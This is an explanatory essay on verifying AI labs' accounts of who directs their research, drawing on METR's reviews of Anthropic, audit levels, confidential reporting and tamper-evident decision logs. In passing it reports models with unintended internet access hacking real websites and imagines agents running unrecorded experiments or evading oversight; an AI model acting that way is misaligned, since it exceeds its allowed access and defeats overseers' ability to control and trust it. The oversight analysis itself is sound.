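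METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that, by one of the company's leading indicators, research was going 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "below two".

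Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value exceeded 2 would be 46 per cent. That chance would be somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. A reader of the public statement would have guessed a much smaller chance.

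In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A lab could describe its research direction in the same way. If it estimated that agents chose 49 per cent of its experiments, it could accurately say that people still chose most of them, without mentioning that it couldn't tell 49 per cent from 55.

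### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based its November conclusions on far more evidence than it had in May. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, working roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

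METR's access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Of all the planned work, that check came closest to examining how the research agenda is set, although it would have shown only how the computing power was divided, not who decided it.

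METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
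| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

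The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in an earlier document, and that adding its newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that one model had made a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, AI would have raised it from 1 to 1.8, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but much less sure about the 80 per cent. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because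 each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

The finding closest to research direction was that, on the parts of model training that matter most, AI still couldn't do major work fully autonomously, though researchers saw "signs of life" that hinted this could soon change. This is good evidence that people still took part in the most important work in October, but weaker evidence that they directed it, because a contribution stops being fully autonomous as soon as a person approves it. The published account of the researcher who tried more ideas doesn't show who directed that work either, because it doesn't record whether people or agents thought of the ideas.

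Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have let other researchers debate those interpretations.

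The public therefore has to trust METR. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That worry might lead an evaluator to soften its criticism, though METR did publish an estimate and a complaint about redactions that were both awkward for Anthropic.

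### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

At the start of November, Anthropic told investors in the amended prospectus for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's next two statements are compatible, though they seemed to conflict. The first covers only its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and the second looks ahead to later models. Zinner reports that in a document of 9 November on Mythos 5.2, the company said the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, explaining that it based this on its overall rate of progress and the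 models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If, for example, scores rose by an average of 10 points a year over METR's period and by 12 in the fastest earlier stretch, a present pace of 20 would be twice the first figure but only 1.7 times the second. Readers could also disagree about causes. If AI explains 80 per cent of a doubling, one reader could say that AI plausibly caused the acceleration, and another that AI alone raised the pace to only 1.8 times the baseline.

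In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the lab would rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. In this case, Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before it thought any current model had met it. That counts in favour of its honesty. However, the declaration appeared in a document for investors, who had more reason than regulators to welcome it.

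A lab that says people choose its experiments needs to specify which model and which period it means. Brinsa notes that a lab can already be using a model internally to help shape its successor while the public record ends with the model before it. The lab could correctly report that people chose most experiments when its staff used the older model, even if the newer one has since begun to choose many more than the older one did.

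### Mistakes an honest lab could make

People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR's scepticism about the February survey came partly from a trial it ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it.

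This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR (2026) gathered new data that pointed towards a real speed-up, but the comparison had become less reliable because some programmers held back tasks that they might have had to do without AI. The earlier result is still relevant because it showed that people were wrong about their own speed and didn't notice even after finishing the work.

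A researcher who can misjudge how long a task took may also misremember who thought of an experiment. She might take up an agent's suggestion and recall it a month later as her own, or credit the agent with an idea of hers that it had only reworded. Nobody seems to have measured which error is more common. The origin of an idea would also be harder to establish than the length of a task, which a clock can record.

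People can also answer the same question accurately but interpret it differently. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this could mean at least four things. AI might be as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. It might be as useful as having four times as many staff, which would help much less because four people rarely get four times as much done as one. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, although people do some of that work only because AI makes it easy. Or the figure might reflect the share of the work that AI does.

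Redwood Research shows how much depends on the meaning. It treats about two-thirds of AI progress as coming from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. If computing power for experiments stays the same, its rough model is

overall pace = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓.

If staff really worked four times as fast at everything, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research guessed that staff were actually closer to 1.55 times as fast, which would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or a factor of roughly 40, whereas in Redwood Research's model a factor of 5.3 would be enough.

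Other estimates for the same company differ just as widely. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) infers from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's engineers merge that coding agents alone made its researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR, where he works, disagree. In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. In Redwood Research's model, that would make progress almost three times as fast, well above METR's estimate of twice as fast. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which could explain part of the gap. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

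Even a single set of answers can give different estimates, depending on whether the lab reports the median or the mean. The LessWrong commenter wunan mentions an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users in which the median speed-up was 2 but the mean was above 3, because a few people gave very high answers. The commenter doubts both figures, citing METR's 2025 trial.

The question "who chose this experiment?" is at least as ambiguous as "how much faster are you?". Suppose a researcher in the invented lab asks an agent why other agents still forget instructions after taking notes. The agent offers five explanations, and she picks the second. The agent then designs a test of it, and the research lead approves the test. If the lab ran a hundred experiments this way, it could report that people chose all of them or that agents did, depending on which step it counted.

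A lab can have a model read the records instead of relying on people's memories, as Anthropic did when a Claude model judged how much of its research Claude led. The judge applies one standard to every case and doesn't protect anyone's reputation, but it may share habits with the model whose work it rates. If Claude tends to write "as you suggested" when the idea was its own, a Claude judge may wrongly credit the researcher. The judge could also give Claude too much credit. If a researcher chooses between explanations by typing only "the second one", the judge may conclude that Claude led, even if she had spent the morning discussing them with colleagues. Reading more transcripts wouldn't correct either mistake.

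Anthropic had Claude review the August report, and Mowshowitz notes that the review included one of the same concerns he raised. This is some evidence that Claude doesn't simply favour the lab that made it, but its review could still miss the same problems that Anthropic misses.

A lab also can't report what it doesn't know. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. If a lab can miss that, it can also miss an agent that runs an extra experiment and uses the result to decide what to propose next. The lab would then report in good faith that a person had chosen every experiment.

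### What a lab gains from each answer

Investors have reason to reward a lab that reports a lot of automation, because they expect its research to become faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, its core business plan, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Tom's Hardware points out that the company published its June figures on code and productivity days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them. Reporting high automation also helps a lab recruit ambitious researchers, who want to work where they can test many more ideas. If the lab sells AI agents, such reports also help advertise them.

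Other audiences would rather hear that people are in charge. A regulator is less likely to restrict research that people direct. Crossing the threshold in Anthropic's own policy brings added obligations, including ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of all its critical AI development. In court, a lab accused of carelessness would want to show that a responsible person had considered each important decision. But a lab that insists its staff chose every experiment also accepts responsibility for the harmful ones. Researchers also take pride in their judgement, so they may understate how much a model contributed to it.

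A lab can please both groups by saying that AI does most of the work and people make the decisions. This is roughly what OpenAI told the public in September, and it may well be true. But a lab would have good reason to say it even if it were false, so hearing it should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that people direct a lab's research. If the lab would give this assurance 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 90 per cent of the time when it was false, then

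probability after the assurance = (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 71 per cent.

A lab can give investors and regulators different accounts of the same work without lying. It could tell investors only about the agent's steps in the experiment on forgotten instructions, and tell regulators only about the steps people took. In a lab with several departments, both accounts may go out without anyone comparing them.

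A detailed record of who chose which experiments would also reveal to competitors what the lab had tried and what it was trying next. The lab therefore has a commercial reason to withhold the best evidence about its research direction, whether or not that evidence is flattering. Outsiders can't infer from a redaction that the lab is hiding something embarrassing, or assume that the evidence it does release is representative.

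### Which self-reports deserve more trust

The table ranks kinds of self-report from weakest to strongest as evidence of who chose a lab's experiments. The order is a judgement based on the errors and incentives described above, because no outsider has tested these kinds of report against one another.

| Kind of self-report | Example | Main weakness when the question is who chose an experiment |
|---|---|---|
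| General assurance | OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities | "Set" has no definition, and there is nothing to count |
| Informal poll | Anthropic's emoji votes on speed-up | Each voter can mean something different, and colleagues can see the votes |
| Survey with defined terms and precise answers | The kind that METR recommended to Anthropic in May | Staff rely on memory and may protect their reputations |
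| A lab's own model rating work records | Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads | The judge may share the agents' blind spots, and conversations leave no record |
| Answers that staff give when they make a decision | The questionnaire that Chan and colleagues proposed for major approvals | Staff may rush, and small experiments need no approval |
| Counts from original records, using definitions published beforehand | The share of experiments that an agent first proposed, taken from dated logs | Ideas may come from unrecorded conversations, and the lab chooses what to log |

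The third and fourth rows could reasonably be swapped. At a lab where researchers settle most questions aloud, a careful survey would capture decisions that a model reading transcripts would miss. The model is the better choice where people work mainly through agents, because the transcripts remain available and someone can repeat the rating later with a different judge. For example, in *Notes*, METR's series of shorter studies, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains, as an alternative to asking them.

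Definitions matter most in the last row, because a lab that decides what "first proposed" means after seeing the logs can choose the meaning that gives the more convenient figure. Publishing the definition before looking at the logs makes an inconvenient result harder to explain away.

A lab's statement also deserves more weight when it goes against the lab's interests. When Anthropic said that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated its productivity gain, it weakened a figure that investors would have liked, so the caveat is more credible than the figure. An admission that agents had chosen many of a lab's largest experiments would be harder to interpret, because it would worry regulators but might excite investors. It would be most convincing in a document addressed to regulators.

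A prospectus has a different advantage because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. This gives a company a reason to avoid outright falsehoods, but it also encourages cautious wording. "May imminently meet" would have been hard to prove false whether Anthropic crossed the threshold that week or six months later. A sentence such as "our researchers direct our AI systems" would be just as safe to print. A figure for the share of experiments that agents had proposed would be much riskier for the company to publish, and so more useful to a reader.

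## Who could check a lab's account, and how?

Outsiders can most easily check the evidence a lab leaves in public. Job listings show which teams it is building, papers show some of what those teams studied, and spending gives a rough idea of how much computing power it has. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate two of their fourteen metrics, the number of researchers and the division of computing power. Estimates based on spending would not show in detail what the processors are doing.

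These traces are mostly useful for studying agenda-setting. If a lab advertises thirty jobs in robotics and none in AI safety, its priorities have probably shifted. But the listings would look the same whether a research director chose the new priority or approved a model's plan. Papers leave out most of the projects a lab dropped, and few explain who thought of each experiment. Public traces therefore reveal very little about experiment choice, and only as much about the evaluation of results as the lab decides to publish.

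An outside body can learn more by asking every lab the same questions. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) does this to compare how transparent AI developers are. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes a question about how Anthropic acquired its training data. The answer quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation that lists kinds of sources, such as public web pages and users who opted in, but not how much data came from each.

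A broad question about research direction could get an equally broad answer, such as "our researchers set priorities with help from Claude". It would be better to ask for numbers, such as the size of the largest run an agent may start without approval, or how many of the twenty experiments that used the most computing power last quarter were first proposed by an agent. The answers would reveal something about how experiments are chosen, but not which ideas a model had screened out before anyone saw them. Outsiders would also have to take the numbers on trust.

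### Confidential reports to governments

A lab might give a government information that it won't publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, and they name four promising metrics to start with: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Reports on high-stakes decisions could show who proposed a large training run and how much the person who approved it relied on a model. These reports would miss most decisions about which experiments to run, because those don't need approval.

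The case for confidentiality is that competitors would most like to see the most revealing figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine the reports into industry-wide aggregates. Readers could still follow the trend, and a lagging company would have less to fear because an aggregate doesn't show where any one company stands.

Suppose five labs report that agents first proposed 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 per cent of their largest experiments, and the government publishes the average, 40 per cent. A lab that knows its own figure can then calculate

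average of the other labs = (*n* × published average − own figure) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of labs. The lab at 20 per cent would get (5 × 40 − 20) ÷ 4 = 45 per cent, which doesn't tell it what any particular rival is doing. If only two labs reported, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

The average also hides the lab at 90 per cent, the one the public would most want to know about. The government could publish how many labs are above 50 per cent as well, without naming them. It would need to write the definitions itself, or the five figures might not measure the same thing.

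Confidential reports can still be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations could collect the data using standard methods. Someone in government also needs time to examine the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to this problem in a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing. Since there are roughly five frontier labs to cover, the institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

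### Evaluators and staff inside the lab

An evaluator working inside a lab could attend the meetings where staff choose between research proposals and ask why they rejected some. This would reveal a lot about how the lab sets its agenda and evaluates results, since people often settle both by talking. The choice of experiments is harder to observe because agents make many of these choices overnight and leave more logs than anyone can read. The evaluator's presence may also change what she sees. For example, a research lead may read transcripts that she usually skips.

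Evaluators tend to examine what their terms of reference cover, and existing standards mostly don't cover research direction. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documents. It doesn't require access to the development process or to the people who built the systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires a company to have processes for managing AI. A lab could meet both standards without anyone asking who chose its experiments.

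Staff may know things that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about. An engineer might notice that the lead approves every proposal within a minute, or that a colleague's research plan came straight from an agent. Staff disclosures could therefore reveal any of the three kinds of decision, but only if someone notices the problem and is troubled by it. If researchers gradually let agents choose more and everyone likes the results, nobody will report it.

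The law might not protect a researcher who reports only that AI agents now choose the experiments. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

### How much an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. It defines four assurance levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. At higher levels, auditors see more information and take less of the company's account on trust.

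| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Evidence about how the company makes decisions | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews about reporting lines | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Decision records, computing allocations, interviews about what happens in practice | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
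| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to any decision, with major ones reviewed as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with early investment. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

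At level 1, the auditor could learn who has the authority to approve a training run, but not whether a model wrote the plan. She would need at least level 2 to reconstruct who made a decision. For the note-keeping method in the invented lab, she would need the earliest version of the proposal, the options the agent discarded, the document the research lead read, her reply, and the computing records that show what the lab then ran. The dates would show who put each idea in writing first. Interviews could recover some of what people said in conversation.

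The level 2 interviews cover staff in safety, security, policy and product, but not researchers. An auditor who wanted to know who chose the experiments would have to add researchers to the list. At level 3 she could question anyone relevant, but her continuous access to internal messages would cover only those about safety and security. That might exclude a debate about which idea looked most promising. If the lab had presented human direction as a safeguard, she would have good grounds for asking to see that debate, because her job includes verifying safety claims.

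Brundage and colleagues also warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might trace all the decisions about a lab's flagship model and correctly report that people made them. But agents could still be choosing nearly all the experiments on small internal models, where many of the ideas for the next flagship begin.

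An audit can also go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer holds. A finding about who chooses experiments should probably expire whenever the lab gives its agents a much better model.

### What the law requires and companies have promised

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 lets the state trust frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The duty that seems most relevant to research inside a lab, quoted by Chan and colleagues, requires each large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including "risks resulting from a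 frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A lab could meet this duty by describing its monitoring software and its limits on agents, without mentioning who chooses the experiments.

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks that auditors should examine into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. They say these categories largely match those in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. None of the duties these works describe would make a lab disclose who directs its research, but a regulator worried about models evading oversight could reasonably ask.

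Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding to the California and New York requirements. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports. This would help check a lab's account of its research direction only if the risk report discussed the subject, because an evaluator who reviews a report may not look far beyond it.

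Federal policy relies more on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed in September to an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He had earlier called for evaluators with "employee-like access", and says that Anthropic committed to this and has begun working with them. Such access could be enough to see how a lab sets its agenda, depending on whether it is closer to a new engineer's or a research director's.

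These proposals may not become law soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

OpenAI says it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that it will keep publishing its own figures even if not required to. But its September figures didn't include who chose the experiments, so any legal requirement would need to cover that separately.

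### Objections to outside checks

Labs have a legitimate interest in keeping their research secret, and a list of who proposed which experiments would reveal it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and point to company mergers, where "clean teams" examine a firm's secrets in an isolated environment and take no part in decisions that could benefit from knowing those secrets. Similarly, an auditor could read a lab's decision records on its premises and take away only the totals.

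The lab may then redact what the auditor publishes, so it matters whether the auditor can comment on the redactions. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed what the public version left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, but doesn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. Readers are better served when the auditor can discuss the redactions, because they at least learn whether an outsider thought the secrecy was justified. This matters most where the redactions are extensive, as in METR's November assessment.

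A lab could also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold records. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. A lab that won't show who approved its largest training runs would then get a worse report than one that shows an embarrassing record.

A harder problem is that evaluators depend on the labs that admit them. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models. A company that disliked a finding could withdraw that access. The pool of experts is also small, and people move between checking labs and working for them. Since finishing work on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

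To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a lab. At level 3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These rules don't help if a company can refuse to let the auditor in, so a legal right of access would probably do more than any of them. Without one, regular reviews of every lab could apply some pressure, because a company that refused to take part would be conspicuously absent. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry.

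Researchers may object to a record of who approved each experiment because it would also show who approved the bad ones, and a manager could use it in a performance review. Staff who feared that would write their reasons defensively or make decisions off the record. The lab could give outsiders job titles instead of names and keep the record out of performance reviews. It could also log everything an agent does but record people only when they make a decision, which is far less intrusive than monitoring their screens constantly.

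Cost is a weaker objection for the largest labs. In August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most each used more than $7,000 of computing a day on them. At that rate, seven people would spend about $1 million, the price of a level 2 audit, in a month of working days. The same bill could cripple a small developer, which is one reason to limit deep audits to the companies nearest the frontier. Staff time may be a greater burden than the fee, since the people best able to answer an auditor's questions are also those the lab most wants doing research.

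Finally, a measure can lose its value once people try to meet it. If a regulator required people to propose at least half of a lab's experiments, the lab could split one researcher's idea into ten small experiments and count all ten as proposed by people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect those criteria from gaming. An auditor could pick decisions at random and vary the questions, asking about discarded options in one case and success criteria in the next. Preparing for that is much harder than raising a single percentage to 50. Any figure with a penalty attached will still become less reliable over time, so regulators may learn more from figures that only trigger further questions.

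### A record made at the time

Even an auditor with full access can't recover a discussion that nobody wrote down, so a lab that wants to prove later that people directed its research has to start keeping records now. For each major decision, the record should show who proposed it, what options the approver saw, who approved it and what changed as a result. In the invented lab, an agent tested forty versions of the note-keeping reward over a weekend and then asked for 500 processors to develop the best one. The record for that request might look like this:

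| Field | Entry | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Give version 31 of the reward 500 processors for two weeks | Whether the computing records show the same run |
| First proposal | The research lead suggested rewarding notes; an agent suggested version 31 | Whether either idea appears earlier in an agent's log |
| Options | The agent tested forty versions and showed the lead one | Whether a discarded version did better on another measure |
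| Evidence opened | A two-page summary and one graph, but no transcripts | Whether the lead could have spotted a fault in the test |
| Approval | The research lead, 12 minutes after the request | Whether a model drafted her reply |
| Changes | She cut the run from three weeks to two | Whether she ever changes more than the length of a run |

Software could fill in most of the record from existing logs. If the lead spent ten minutes per decision on the rest, and the lab made 200 major decisions a quarter, this would take about 33 hours of staff time a quarter.

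The lab could still rewrite the record before an audit. To make that detectable, it could use a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint would also depend on the previous one:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1).

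If somebody altered an entry from March, every later fingerprint would change. The lab could send its latest fingerprint to a regulator each week. The regulator couldn't read the record from the fingerprint, so the research would stay secret. But an auditor who saw the record a year later could tell whether anyone had edited it. Brundage and colleagues expect tamper-evident logging of a company's whole infrastructure only at level 4, but protecting a few hundred entries a quarter is much easier.

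Fingerprints can't prevent false entries. A researcher could name herself as the source of an agent's idea, although the agent's dated log might contradict her. They also can't reveal decisions that the lab never recorded. To find those, an auditor could compare the record with the lab's computing use:

coverage = processor-hours in runs with a recorded decision ÷ all processor-hours used for experiments.

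If the invented lab recorded only the two-week run, coverage would be 92 per cent, but the record would leave out the weekend runs in which the agent chose one version out of forty.
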